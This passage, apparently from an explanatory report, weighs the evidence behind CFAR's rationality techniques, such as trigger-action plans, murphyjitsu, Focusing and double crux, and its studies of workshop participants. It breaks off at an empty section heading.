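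Individual studies also show the importance of motivation. In *Attaining Personal Goals*, Koestner, Lekes and colleagues (2002) followed people's progress on weekend goals in one study and on New Year's resolutions in another. Implementation intentions were associated with more progress on the weekend goals but had no direct benefit for the resolutions. In both studies, their effect depended on how closely the goal matched the person's own interests and values. A student who is writing a thesis mainly to please her parents may therefore benefit less from her coffee-mug plan than one who cares about the subject.

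The plans may harm some people. Powers, Koestner and Topciu (2005), in *Implementation Intentions, Perfectionism, and Goal Progress*, ran two studies to test whether perfectionism changes the effect of such plans, and in the first they had people form plans for New Year's resolutions. *How to maximize implementation intention effects* reports an apparent lack of benefit for people high in "socially prescribed" perfectionism, meaning those who judged themselves by other people's standards. Powers and colleagues ended with a stronger warning, quoted by the sports blog *Walled and Roofed* (2008), that for some people the plans may lead to "the purgatory of self-criticism and unfulfilled goals". CFAR heard something very similar from its guests in the lift. A specific plan makes it easier for self-critical people to notice that they have failed, and people who put off a thesis chapter are quite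 often self-critical.

CFAR recommends combining the plans with "gain-pain movies", in which people imagine having reached the goal, then imagine the obstacles in the way, and repeat this several times. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen developed the method under the name mental contrasting. Sabien cites a 2010 experiment by Adriaanse and colleagues in which mental contrasting and if-then plans together reduced unhealthy snacking more than either did alone. In other studies, mental contrasting strengthened commitment only when people thought the goal was achievable.

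### The inner simulator and murphyjitsu

Trigger-action plans help someone who knows what to do but forgets or gets distracted. They don't reveal whether the larger plan is any good. For that, CFAR teaches people to consult the inner simulator, its name for the intuitive sense of what will happen next. A person who sees a laptop balanced on the edge of a table in a busy office expects it to fall, without having to reason about it.

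Sabien gives three ways of using the inner simulator. People can imagine the start of a scene and see how they expect it to end. They can picture an outcome and check how surprised they would be. Or they can assume that a plan has already failed and see what explanation comes to mind, which CFAR calls pre-hindsight. All three need concrete detail. A student who plans to "work harder on my thesis" has nothing to picture. If she instead plans to sit down in the kitchen with chapter two on Tuesday at nine, she immediately remembers that her flatmate is home on Tuesdays and likes to talk.

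Murphyjitsu turns these questions into a procedure for strengthening a plan. The name joins Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will, to the martial art of jujitsu. The student could go through it like this:

1. **Choose a goal.** She wants to send her supervisor a full draft by 30 April.
2. **Outline the plan in concrete steps.** She will write from nine to eleven every weekday and finish one of the chapter's four parts each fortnight.
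3. **Check for surprise.** She imagines that it is 1 May and there is no draft. She isn't surprised at all, so the plan needs work.
4. **Explain the failure.** The likeliest story is that she lost her Tuesdays to her flatmate and then got stuck on the statistical analysis in part three.
5. **Prevent it.** She decides to spend Tuesdays in the library, and to arrange a meeting with her supervisor in the week when she expects to reach part three.
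6. **Repeat steps three to five.** She imagines that the new plan has failed too. She continues until failure would really shock her.

On the second round the student is still only mildly surprised. She can easily see herself cancelling the meeting because she has nothing good enough to show. This is useful to know, and she probably wouldn't have written it down if someone had simply asked her what might go wrong.

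Research supports CFAR's view that people need some such check. Sabien describes a classic experiment in which 37 psychology students predicted how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as it could. Their average prediction was 48.6 days, and they took 55.5. Asking for a pessimistic estimate therefore isn't enough, but the students didn't use murphyjitsu, so the experiment doesn't show whether that technique would have helped.

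The closest research on the remedy is a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington on "prospective hindsight". They asked some people to imagine that an outcome had already happened and others to imagine that it might happen. According to Sabien, the first group thought of more plausible ways it could come about. The decision researcher Gary Klein turned the idea into the pre-mortem, in which a team assumes that its project has failed and explains why. Klein has used pre-mortems as a consultant to organisations and published several case studies.

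More explanations help only if they include the right ones and people act on them. The student could list ten reasons for failure and miss the one that stops her. The 1989 comparison, as Sabien reports it, measured how many plausible paths people could think of. It doesn't show that their plans worked out better. A case study can't show that either, since nobody knows how the same project would have gone without a pre-mortem. Murphyjitsu also adds the check for surprise and the repeated rounds to the pre-mortem. CFAR says it has strong anecdotal support but no formal research for the whole procedure, even though the class containing it is graded "firm".

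CFAR itself teaches that intuitive expectations are good where people have plenty of experience and poor elsewhere, which is a further problem with relying on surprise. A driver skidding on ice for the first time will feel a strong urge to brake hard, which is the wrong thing to do. People also seem to judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can imagine it, so a vivid disaster may feel more probable than it is. The student has years of experience of her own mornings and very little of writing thesis chapters, so her intuition is probably a good guide to whether she will cancel the meeting but a bad one to how long part three will take. She would do better to ask several older students how long theirs took.

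### Goal factoring and aversions

The student now has a sensible plan and still expects to avoid part of it. Goal factoring is for finding out what an activity is supposed to achieve and whether something else would achieve it better. CFAR explains it with two people who both want the last orange at a market. Once the farmer asks what they want it for, it turns out that one needs the peel for mulled wine and the other wants to eat the fruit, so both can have all they want. The steps are:

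1. Choose something you do or are thinking of doing, preferably something costly.
2. Prepare to accept any answer, including that you should carry on as before.
3. List all the goals the activity serves, including awkward ones such as status. Then try a "button test": if you could press a button and get everything on the list without doing the activity, would you hesitate? If so, you have probably missed a goal.
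4. Brainstorm other ways to meet each goal separately, then try to combine them.
5. Imagine carrying out the new plan, and run murphyjitsu on it.

Valentine Smith applied the method to grading while he was teaching students and developing rationality seminars. He identified four purposes for grading, including giving feedback and motivating students, but hesitated at the imaginary button and then found two more. He considered replacements such as assigning grades at random and dealing with the complaints. Eventually he had students mark their own tests in class, using a different pen, as he projected each solution. He found that this served all six purposes and took much less of his time.

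The student applies the technique to her plan to "finish a polished draft before I show it to anyone". She wants to satisfy the university, get her argument straight and look competent to her supervisor. She hesitates at the button because she is also curious about what her data show. The university requires a chapter, so she still has to write one, but nothing on her list requires her to polish it in secret. A two-page outline and an hour's conversation would help her straighten out the argument sooner.

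She still doesn't want to send the outline, so she tries the companion technique, aversion factoring, in which a person keeps the activity and breaks the dislike of it into parts. CFAR developed it from the way Andrew Critch dealt with his reluctance to climb trees for exercise on his walk to work. He realised that he was afraid of falling and disliked arriving at the cafeteria in dirty clothes, so he kept to the lowest branches, practised falling and bought dark jeans. That helped, but he still climbed less than he expected. He paid close attention during his next session and noticed that he hated having sap on his hands afterwards. The sap was harmless, so he decided to get used to it. He held his hands in mud for ten minutes, until the unpleasantness dropped from three out of ten to two, and did the same with sap the next day.

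Sabien recommends first checking what is attractive about the activity, then listing every unpleasant part, however silly, and drawing a diagram of how the parts connect. People can then change their circumstances, as Critch did with the jeans, or their reaction, as he did with the sap. Some aversions are worth keeping, such as an aversion to standing next to fast traffic.

The student finds that she doesn't mind reading or making graphs. She dreads reopening the file with her supervisor's old comments and admitting that she may have used the wrong statistical test. The question about the test is practical, and the department's statistician can answer it. As for the comments, she could copy Critch and sit and read them until they bother her less. If the dread turned out to be vaguer or deeper, CFAR would probably suggest Gendlin's Focusing.

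CFAR says that goal factoring isn't based on any particular body of psychological research. The further reading includes related work, such as a 1995 study by Sheldon and Kasser, which found greater well-being among people whose everyday goals matched their larger ones. This is a correlation, and happier people may find it easier to live as they want to. The handbook also says that people quickly get better at generating ideas with practice, but the study it refers to doesn't support this. It followed 1,600 children, and their scores fell steeply as they grew older.

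Aversion factoring has a somewhat stronger connection to research, because it borrows from cognitive therapy and exposure therapy. Sabien cites a 2007 meta-analysis by Norton and Price in which both worked for anxiety disorders when compared with relaxation techniques. But that evidence concerns the treatment of clinical disorders. Someone who dislikes sticky hands or a supervisor's comments has a much milder problem, and usually has no therapist after a workshop. CFAR bases its case for both factoring techniques on its own experience of refining them and on reports from alumni, and offers no controlled test of either.

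### Resolve cycles

By now the student may have spent a whole morning thinking about why she isn't writing. CFAR's remedy for too much planning is the resolve cycle. She picks a problem, sets a timer for five minutes and tries to solve the problem completely before the time runs out. Making a plan to solve it later doesn't count. If she fails, she spends another five minutes listing actions that would each take five minutes or less. Then she sets the timer again and does the most promising one.

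She starts with the statistical test. In five minutes she writes to the department's statistician, attaches her results table and asks for an appointment that week. After avoiding the question for two months, she has done all she can about it for now. The chapter is too big for one cycle, so she lists smaller steps, including writing a bad first sentence and pasting in the results table. She picks another step from the list and sends her supervisor the headings.

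For people who get stuck, Sabien suggests asking how a particular friend would solve the problem, or imagining a billion-dollar prize for solving it in time. He admits that the technique sounds like advice from someone who doesn't want to help, and says CFAR offers it, with some embarrassment, because it works surprisingly often. One guess is that it works because a short time limit lets people stop asking whether the effort is worthwhile and stop censoring odd ideas. CFAR calls all such explanations after-the-fact and untested.

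The most relevant research in the handbook is Robert Boice's work on academics. Boice found that prolific professors often wrote for at least fifteen minutes every day, while less productive ones wrote in longer but less frequent sessions. When less productive professors took up brief daily writing, they wrote more and had more ideas. However, Boice studied a daily habit, and a resolve cycle is a single timed attempt. On this evidence, the student should probably keep her trigger-action plan going and use the timer when she gets stuck. She can easily test a resolve cycle, since a failed one takes only five minutes.

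### From a tested component to a workshop

CFAR workshops teach implementation intentions, but the meta-analyses of that technique are hard to use as evidence that the workshops work, partly because CFAR has changed the method. In the standard form, the second half of the plan is the behaviour the person wants, such as taking the stairs, but CFAR often has people plan only to look at the stairs. This may well be an improvement for the self-critical people whom Powers and colleagues worried about, but it may be a weaker plan for everyone else. Sheeran and colleagues included plans with purely mental responses in their review, so CFAR's version isn't wholly outside the research, but the overall averages don't show how well it works. CFAR also tells guests to "adjust your seat", meaning they should alter each technique until it suits them, so nobody can know in advance what they will end up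 doing.

The effect sizes also come from people whom researchers had asked to make a plan. CFAR workshop participants learn a dozen or more techniques in a few days, then go home and have to remember to use them. If trigger-action plans raised performance by 0.65 standard deviations for those who made them, but only one participant in five still made them after six months and the others gained nothing, the average benefit would be 0.13 standard deviations.

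A workshop could also be more effective than its separate components. Participants have paid for the course and often care a great deal about their goals, and if-then plans work best for motivated people. They also practise with a partner. *retrospective on teaching rationality workshops*, an organiser's account of running afternoon classes for a local EA group, argues that people learn these skills by doing them, and learn best where practice is the default. If so, a good workshop might get far more people to use a technique than a psychologist's written instructions would. But these motivated participants might have made progress that year anyway, so their success afterwards is hard to interpret without a comparison group.

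Only a trial of the workshop itself can show which of these effects is larger, and a small benefit would be very hard to detect. Researchers need about 37 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.65 at the usual standard of significance. They need about 930 in each group to detect an effect of 0.13, and the total of about 1,860 is more than CFAR's own count of all its workshop alumni.

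## Techniques for inner conflict, feelings and disagreement

Suppose the student with the unfinished thesis has tried all the planning techniques and still feels heavy whenever she opens the chapter. Those techniques mostly treat such a feeling as an obstacle. In its other main group of techniques, CFAR assumes the feeling may be right, because people often notice things they haven't yet put into words. CFAR approaches disagreement in the same way, assuming that someone who disagrees has probably noticed something too.

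### From correcting biases to consulting feelings

Correcting one bias can leave a person worse off if another bias was compensating for it. For example, people tend to underestimate how long projects take, which makes them too willing to start long ones, but they also give too little weight to distant rewards, which makes them too unwilling. These errors partly cancel out, so someone who learns to estimate time accurately and changes nothing else may stop starting projects. A student in CFAR's early classes could easily overlook this risk and conclude that she should overrule her gut judgements, because the research on cognitive biases behind those classes mostly concerns gut judgements that go wrong.

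The names of two classes show how CFAR's approach changed. CoZE first stood for "comfort zone expansion", because the staff assumed that guests' comfort zones were too small. They later replaced "expansion" with "exploration" and told people to find out why a barrier was there before crossing it. Internal double crux was first called "propagating urges", and CFAR later described the class's aim as finding motivation through truth-seeking instead of coercion or self-deception.

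### Focusing

Eugene Gendlin developed Focusing after studying why some psychotherapy patients improve and others don't. According to the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, he found in hundreds of hours of recorded sessions that only the clients who turned their attention inward in a particular way made progress. He then wrote instructions for the others.

The instructions centre on what Gendlin called a felt sense, a vague bodily feeling about a whole situation. One writer quoted in *The Felt Sense* experiences part of his social anxiety as a hard barrier pressing against the middle of his chest. Gendlin's method has six steps, which the student could follow like this:

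1. **Clear a space.** She sits quietly, asks herself what is bothering her, and sets each answer aside without going into it.
2. **Find the felt sense.** She picks the thesis and notices how the whole subject feels in her body. There is a tightness under her ribs.
3. **Look for a handle.** She tries out words or images for the feeling. "Scared" isn't right, and "bored" is worse. "Pretending" is close.
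4. **Compare the two.** She goes back and forth between the word and the feeling until they fit.
5. **Ask.** She asks herself what it is about the thesis that feels like pretending.
6. **Receive the answer.** She accepts whatever comes without arguing. It occurs to her that she no longer believes the chapter's main claim.

The attitude people bring to Focusing matters as much as the order of its steps. Tricycle contrasts Focusing with mindfulness meditation, in which people note a sensation and return to the breath. In Focusing, they stay with the sensation as they might stay with a distressed friend.

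CFAR grades its Focusing class "firm". *Focusing* acknowledges that CFAR doesn't teach Gendlin's complete technique, but says that most alumni have found CFAR's version useful. CFAR's instructors particularly emphasize the search for a fitting word.

The recordings suggest that turning inward helps clients progress, but they show only a correlation. Clients who found it easy may have had milder problems. To learn whether teaching the skill helps, researchers would have to teach it to some clients and not others. CFAR says that Gendlin spent a long time checking whether the taught version worked, but doesn't say what he found. His *Focusing-Oriented Experiential Psychotherapy* is mainly a guide for therapists, with advice on three common obstacles: intellectual speculation, drowning in emotion and attacking oneself. Workshop guests practising at home have no therapist to notice when they run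 into one of these.

Even good results in therapy wouldn't show whether the words people find are true, which is what matters most to a teacher of rationality. A phrase can bring relief because it is accurate or merely because it is comforting. To find out which, the student should reread the chapter and check whether its main claim fails.

### Comfort zone exploration

In CoZE, people learn about a reluctance by testing it. They pick something they don't normally do and feel somewhat blocked from doing, such as singing in front of others or asking a stranger for a favour. Next they consider what the block might be protecting them from. CFAR borrows the writer G. K. Chesterton's advice not to remove a fence before finding out why somebody put it up. Then they design a small experiment that won't upset their lives, try it, and pay close attention to what happens and how they feel. Afterwards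 they may decide to go further or to leave the block in place. The barn session at the January 2026 workshop, where guests did odd things or things they had long put off, was very probably this class.

CoZE resembles graded exposure, in which an anxious person approaches what they fear in small steps. Woodhouse and Greenberg, in *A simple way to overcome irrational fears*, explain that avoiding a feared situation brings short-term relief but entrenches the fear. Good evidence supports exposure, including the meta-analysis of anxiety treatments that Sabien cites for aversion factoring. *Comfort Zone Expansion for Social Interactions*, an independent guide based on CFAR's class, follows this model closely and tells readers to master each step before attempting the next.

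In exposure therapy, however, the therapist and patient have usually agreed that the fear is excessive, and they measure success by how far it falls. CoZE leaves that question open, so someone who tries singing in public, hates it and never does it again has still completed the exercise properly. The clinical research therefore supports CoZE as a treatment for groundless fears, but doesn't show that one or two experiments can tell people which of their fears are groundless. First attempts are often unpleasant, so a single trial will probably make some worthwhile activities look worse than they are. CFAR says that alumni have given promising feedback and that the class still needs work.

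### Hamming questions

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, used to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their fields were, and then why they weren't working on them. CFAR has people ask themselves which problem in their own lives would make the most difference if they solved it, and why they aren't working on it. People tend to fill a bugs list with small problems like lost keys and late emails, and this question gets them to think about larger ones, like a failing marriage or the wrong career.

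Focusing helps with both parts. People can say a possible answer aloud ("my biggest problem is money") and notice whether it feels true or beside the point. The workshops also include Hamming circles, small groups that discuss each member's problem in turn.

CFAR borrowed the question from a man who was talking to some of the world's best-placed scientists about their research. Ordinary people often have good reasons for not working on their largest problem, such as being unable to afford to quit a bad job. The question is still worth asking, because it takes a few minutes and some people have never asked it.

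### Internal double crux

Internal double crux (IDC) is for people who want two incompatible things. CFAR taught it as a written debate, with the person acting as moderator between two points of view:

1. Find a "should" that conflicts with what you are doing.
2. Give each side a fair name.
3. Take up one point of view and write down one thing that the other overlooks.
4. Switch sides. First write down something true in the last statement, then add one objection.
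5. Repeat until the conflict dissolves or turns into a different one.

The student thinks she should send her supervisor the chapter but keeps holding it back. She first labels the sides "be professional" and "hide". The second name is an insult, so she changes it to "protect my reputation". For the first side she writes, "She can't help with a chapter she hasn't read." For the second she writes, "True, I've been stuck for weeks. But she was cold for a month after my last bad draft." After several rounds she may realise that her underlying doubt is whether she wants an academic career. If so, she starts a new sheet with new names. Sabien recommends setting aside 30 to 90 minutes for the first few attempts and following the format strictly.

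CFAR justified the method by treating the two desires as predictions. If one part of a person expects running to improve her life and another expects the same of staying on the couch, at least one part must be missing something. This is a useful way to look for mistakes, but not every conflict involves one. Someone can understand both running and watching television perfectly well, want to do both, and have time for only one.

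Salamon eventually turned against the technique because she came to think that people often used it to talk themselves into things, with the more verbal side overpowering the less verbal one even when the verbal side was wrong. Her main example is a man she calls Bob, who had burned out working on AI safety. After an IDC session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out. He returned to the work and burned out again about a year later. CFAR dropped IDC from its mainline workshops shortly before the 2020 pause. According to *More details on CFAR's new workshops* (2025), CFAR has kept its good classic classes, with the notable exception of IDC.

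Sabien disagrees. He has taught IDC to well over a hundred people, says it had a very good effect on more than a dozen, and has heard no negative reports. He adds that Salamon had developed her own version, while he kept to a simpler one. Neither side has strong evidence. Bob had burned out before and might have done so again without IDC. The lack of complaints to Sabien is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Bob was delighted straight after the session, and a teacher who heard from him only that week would have counted him as a success.

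### Double crux

Double crux applies the same approach to two people. It was in the curriculum by October 2015. Sabien introduced it to the public in a LessWrong essay, *Double Crux* (Sabien, 2017), where he wrote that the technique had made CFAR rework much of its other teaching.

A belief B is a crux for another belief A if giving up B would change the person's mind about A. A double crux is a crux shared by two people who disagree about both A and B. One believes both and would give up A on learning that B is false, while the other rejects both and would accept A on learning that B is true. If both people accept both conditions, they agree that A is true exactly when B is, and they can stop arguing about A. In *Double Crux*, the handbook's chapter on the technique, Sabien counts this as a win even if nobody ever finds out whether B is true, because the two now agree on what the answer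 depends on.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it concrete. Define the terms, pick a specific case, and talk about actions where possible.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person lists what would change their own mind, and they compare lists.
4. Check the result. Each imagines learning that they were wrong about B and notices any hesitation about changing sides.
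5. Repeat with B if it is still too vague to test.

School uniforms are CFAR's standard example. Suppose two school governors, Maya and Tom, disagree because Maya wants uniforms and Tom doesn't. They first narrow the question to whether their own school should require them from next September. Maya then lists her reasons as bullying, punctuality and the look of the school. Tom lists the cost to parents, pupils' freedom and his belief that uniforms don't change how children treat each other. Bullying is on both lists. Maya says the other benefits wouldn't justify the expense if uniforms didn't reduce bullying, and Tom says he would accept the expense if they did.

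When they check, Tom pictures a family with three children and realises he would still object unless the school helped with the cost. Maya agrees to a fund for poorer families, which removes this objection. They then make the crux testable: "Uniforms would cut the share of pupils who report being teased about their clothes by at least a quarter." The school could survey two year groups anonymously, introduce uniforms in one of them for two terms, and survey both again. One comparison in one school would be weak evidence, and Maya and Tom may well argue about the result, but their quarrel about values has led to a question that a survey can help answer.

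A crux can settle a question in only one direction. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* gives the example of a business owner who hears that a project would bankrupt the company. The owner will certainly drop the project if this is true, but if it is false, the owner still has to decide whether the project is any good. The essay also includes cruxes that are test cases for a general belief. At one training session, a man who thought that advertising destroys value said he would change his mind if beer commercials turned out not to destroy value, since he was most confident that they did.

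*Double Crux* lists four things that people need before starting: willingness to be wrong, good faith, a belief that the question has a true answer, and curiosity. Sabien defends good faith with the example of a bag of marbles, 70% black and 30% white. Guessing "black" every time is the best way to predict the draws, even though some will be white. Likewise, he argues, we misjudge the fewest people by assuming that everyone means well. That is the right policy if all mistakes are equally bad, as they are with marbles. But trusting a swindler usually does more harm than doubting an honest person, so the assumption suits a conversation between colleagues better than a negotiation over money.

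Theory gives double crux only limited support. Under Aumann's agreement theorem in game theory, perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's final opinions can't keep disagreeing, but real people don't meet those conditions. CFAR also cites psychologists' work on defensiveness, which suggests that people accept unwelcome information more easily when they regard changing their minds as a success. Sabien grades the technique "preliminary/tentative" and says that it has not yet been formally studied.

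### Whether most beliefs have a crux

In *Contra double crux*, Gregory Lewis (2017) argued that double cruxes are rare on subjects where reasonable people differ. Few people believe or disbelieve in God because of one argument. An atheist who came to reject the argument from evil would probably remain an atheist, though a slightly less confident one. Even when both people have a crux, their cruxes may differ. Lewis also thought that the benefits come from the good habits that double crux requires, and that people who already have those habits gain nothing from searching for a crux. He preferred a method he had seen excellent philosophers use, in which each person offers their strongest considerations and they first discuss whichever seems most likely to shift someone's confidence.

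CFAR's defenders have several replies. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* points out that a crux can have parts. Someone might quit a job to start a business only if the work would be more fulfilling and their family wouldn't suffer financially. In a comment on *Death by a Single Cut*, a reader objects that combining reasons into one crux can become an empty trick. If Albert and Beth both tell you that Albert has converted to Christianity, you could call "at least one of them told me the truth" your crux, but you could do the same with any set of reasons. The combinations also quickly become unmanageable. Sabien mentions people who have eight reasons, any five of which would be enough, and that makes 56 combinations, too many for two people to discuss.

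Eli Tyre, who taught the class and had worked on it more than anyone else at CFAR over the previous year, had a better answer, which was that many reasons can depend on one unnoticed assumption. You may know the strength of gravity from textbooks, school experiments and general trust in physics, but all of that is irrelevant if you learn you are standing on the moon. In Tyre's more everyday example, one person piles up evidence that global warming will be terrible. The other agrees with all of it but still sees no point in cutting emissions, because they think things are already so bad that only geoengineering can help. Tyre finds such hidden differences surprisingly often, especially when two people with similar goals are deciding what to do.

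Lewis also proposed testing cruxes by comparing confidence levels. If giving up B would force you to give up A, you shouldn't be more confident of A than of B, because A can't be true without B. Someone who is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, but only 60% sure that it would cause a recession, can't be treating the recession as a strict crux. Lewis offered to bet at five to one that even skilled people would break this rule with more than a quarter of the cruxes they named.

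He would probably win, but that wouldn't prove much, because CFAR's staff treat being a crux as a matter of degree. Suppose this person is certain that the tax rise is bad if it causes a recession, and 45% confident that it is bad otherwise. Their overall confidence is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.78. This breaks Lewis's rule, but learning that there would be no recession would still change their mind. Lewis noticed a problem with the looser definition, though. If any shift in confidence counts as a change of mind, then every reason that supports a belief is a crux for it.

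At CFAR's workshops, 124 participants filled in a form after practising double crux in pairs for about twenty minutes, with staff on hand to help. 49% said they had found a double crux. Sabien has said that he would value the technique highly if people could find one in 40 to 70% of disagreements, and would lean towards giving it up at 10 to 25%. But the participants chose their own disagreements, judged their own success, and had more in common than most people who argue, so the result doesn't contradict Lewis's view of subjects like religion.

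The ratings partly support Lewis. People who found a double crux rated the value of their conversation at 8.08 out of 10, compared with 7.56 for those who didn't. Most of the value participants saw evidently came from something other than finding the crux. This is compatible with Sabien's argument that telling people to be open-minded doesn't work, but giving them a crux to look for makes them behave that way. Tyre, too, thought that most of the benefit came from using single moves in ordinary conversation, such as asking oneself "what would change my mind?"

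CFAR once tested double crux by splitting a workshop's participants in half. Tyre and Lauren Lee taught one half the technique, while Sabien discussed with the other half how conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. The double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. But Sabien reported no scores, the groups had different teachers, and only the double crux group had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions. Sabien pointed out this last difference himself. It could account for the whole result, since making disagreements concrete is good advice even without cruxes.

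A reader of the handbook chapter noticed another weakness after trying double crux with several other people on a subject none of them had studied. The participants searched their own beliefs for a crux when they should have learned about the subject, which the reader likens to laypeople debating whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. A CFAR staff member who posts as Dan expects the method to work best on questions such as where two co-founders should direct their startup's efforts, because the two people already have much of the relevant knowledge.

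### Classes added in 2025 and 2026

CFAR advertised its experimental mini-workshop of June 2025 as about half classic material and half new. The mainline workshops since then have kept more of the old curriculum, about two thirds. They still include the bugs list, inner simulator, trigger-action plans, goal factoring, resolve cycles, Focusing, CoZE, Hamming questions and circles, and double crux. They also include pair debugging, in which two people work on one person's problem.

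CFAR groups most of the new third under the heading "honoring who-ness". *More details on CFAR's new workshops* says the staff have no technical definition of the word, but it roughly means the part of a person that cares about a particular project and draws energy from it. For example, a cook who has spent all afternoon on a stew is pleased when a guest notices the one unusual spice, and will probably cook with more energy next time. CFAR thinks a lack of this energy holds back useful work more often than a lack of time or money does.

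The November 2025 workshop had four classes on this theme:

- **Pride**, taught by John Salvatier. CFAR's interest here is in how pride in craftsmanship makes good work easier.
- **Who-friending**, based on *How to Win Friends and Influence People* by the self-help writer Dale Carnegie.
- **Question substitution**, a return to the older research on biases. Participants wrote down the easy questions they were using to judge one another, scored each other on them, and then checked their judgements by talking to the person.
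- **Patternwork**, in which people look for similarities between situations where they reacted oddly strongly.

Surprise logs are a slower form of the same self-observation. People record times when their own actions or reactions surprised them, such as snapping at a friend over a harmless joke. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* lists the practice among the themes of the new workshops, as a way to become aware of more of oneself over time. It could also improve the inner simulator, since each entry records a wrong prediction about oneself.

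Questing, the activity with a "hero" and a "sidekick", is the new workshops' main practice session. Instructors put short interludes between the ten-minute turns for people to pause and reflect. According to *What's going on at CFAR?*, similar activities at the old workshops left many participants feeling hurried or even attacked, while this one felt friendly and spacious. This may be partly because the hero gives the directions, so the sidekick has less opportunity to take over. Salamon says that the staff have tested the new material much less than the old, and compares its current state to the workshops in 2012 and 2013.

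## Trials and surveys of workshop participants

CFAR seems to have run only one randomised trial of its workshops, in the summer of 2012. The staff randomly admitted or rejected some of that summer's applicants, and surveyed both groups before the workshops and again about a year later. They also surveyed each person's friends. Before the workshops, the staff interviewed people about intellectual topics and scored their reasoning. These interviews were probably CFAR's most direct attempt to measure whether its participants form truer beliefs. But the scores proved unreliable and took a lot of work, so the staff never held a second round of interviews.

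Dan Keys, CFAR's research associate, gave the trial's main results three years later in a footnote to another study, *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys 2015). He reported increases in general self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can solve the problems they face, and in emotional stability, which includes resilience to stress. Each increase had less than a 1% chance of arising if the workshop had made no difference.

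Keys warned against relying on these figures, because the trial was small and had many outcomes. If it had 30 unrelated outcomes and the workshop affected none of them, there would still be a 26% chance that at least one would pass the 1% threshold, but under a 4% chance that at least two would. Luck alone is therefore a fairly unlikely explanation for both results. However, significant differences in a small trial are usually overestimates, because only large differences reach significance.

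CFAR was slow to report any of this. Around the end of 2014, it still claimed on its website to be breaking new ground with randomised trials, and a critic advised people not to donate until it published one. A staff member admitted that the claim was out of date and said CFAR would probably randomise admissions again in 2015, but it seems not to have done so. When Keys published his 2015 study, a member of the 2012 control group complained that CFAR had never released the earlier data, and said this made them trust the new results less. Keys replied that the trial had been too small to be informative, that withholding the data had been a mistake, and that he was preparing the numbers. The full results seem never to have appeared. Without the group sizes, the effect sizes and the outcomes that didn't change, nobody outside CFAR can judge how strong the trial's evidence is.

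### The 2013 LessWrong census

Keys added some questions to LessWrong's 2013 census of its readers. Writing as Dan from CFAR in *Practical benefits of rationality*, he compared about 100 respondents who had attended a full CFAR workshop with the other respondents, about 1,300 people. Of the workshop alumni, 44% chose the most favourable answer, that their lives were much better because of their contact with the rationality community, compared with 15% of all respondents.

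He also asked how often people found a new technique that helped them. After he adjusted for age and other kinds of involvement, workshop alumni reported one every 95 days, compared with every 146 days for respondents as a whole. The alumni found more because they tried more techniques; the share of attempts that succeeded was no higher.

Friendship was associated with similar benefits. Half of those who spent time with other LessWrong users "all the time" gave the most favourable answer about their lives, as did 61% of those who had found a romantic partner through the site. People with close LessWrong friends also found a new technique every 85 days, slightly more often than workshop alumni did. Since a CFAR workshop is partly a way to make such friends, the census can't separate the benefits of the classes from those of the friendships.

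Keys acknowledged that the connection could run the other way, since people who already try many things may be more likely to sign up. His later data suggest that the workshops attracted people who already had a growth mindset, the belief that people can change their basic qualities, and did little to strengthen it. CFAR alumni scored higher on growth mindset than other respondents in the census. But participants in the 2015 study already averaged 3.04 out of 4 before their workshop, higher than the alumni's 2.86 in the census, and their scores barely changed afterwards.

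### The 2015 longitudinal study

For his largest study, Keys followed people over time without a control group. Randomising admissions would have been expensive, because it meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year. Without randomising, he could survey many more participants. CFAR asked everyone who attended a workshop between February 2014 and April 2015 to complete a survey about a week beforehand, and 196 people did. Of these, 135 completed a second survey an average of 361 days after the first (range 190 to 564). Their average age was about 27.

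Keys reported 24 outcomes. Many of the questions on well-being and personality came from established psychological scales, while CFAR's staff wrote most of those on behaviour and productivity. The table gives each change in standard deviations of the pre-workshop scores, with positive numbers for improvements. A result is statistically significant here if a change at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

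| Area | Significant improvement | No significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Satisfaction with work or study 0.36; feeling less stuck 0.31; happiness 0.19; life satisfaction 0.17; romantic satisfaction 0.15 | Social satisfaction 0.11; social support 0.11 |
| Personality | Conscientiousness 0.24; self-efficacy 0.16; emotional stability 0.13; extraversion 0.12 | Agreeableness 0.09; growth mindset 0.07; openness 0.01; socially prescribed perfectionism −0.07 |
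| Behaviour | Emotions help more than they hinder 0.41; finding useful techniques 0.34 | Reasoning problem 0.19; useful conversations 0.02 |
| Productivity | Project habits 0.45; motivation at work 0.24 | Efficiency at work 0.21; income 0.05; hours worked −0.10 |

Thirteen of the 24 changes were significant, compared with about one expected by chance. Five would remain significant under a very strict correction that divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests: project habits, emotions, work satisfaction, finding techniques and conscientiousness. CFAR added or dropped eight questions during the study, and Keys left these out of the results. One reader sensibly urged CFAR to publish its planned analyses in advance next time. Still, chance could not explain this pattern, even with eight questions missing. Participants' answers did improve over the year, but it is hard to know why.

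Most of the changes were modest. An improvement of 0.24 in conscientiousness would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to about the 59th. The change in project habits, the largest in the study, would move them to the 67th. For that measure, participants reported how regularly they planned the specific tasks in a project, thought ahead about obstacles, looked into how others had done similar things, and finished what they started. All of these habits improved significantly except looking into how others had done similar things.

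Participants went from finding a useful technique every 98 days to finding one every 59. They heard about new techniques no more often than before, but they tried one every 22 days instead of every 30, and 39% of their attempts succeeded, up from 31%. In the census, alumni had differed from other respondents only in trying more techniques. Both surveys therefore suggest that people try more techniques after a workshop, but the census did not show that they succeed more often.

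The results on work are mixed. People felt like doing the task at hand for 63% of their working time, up from 56%. They rated their efficiency at 69%, up from 65%, a change that just missed statistical significance. Their hours and income stayed about the same. Keys doubted that longer hours would be an improvement, and income changes slowly. He asked about income over the previous 365 days, so people who answered after six months were partly reporting what they had earned before the workshop. Leaving out students didn't change the result. These findings don't rule out an effect on careers, but the gains in productivity are based on people's own ratings of how they work.

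### Why the bias tests settled nothing

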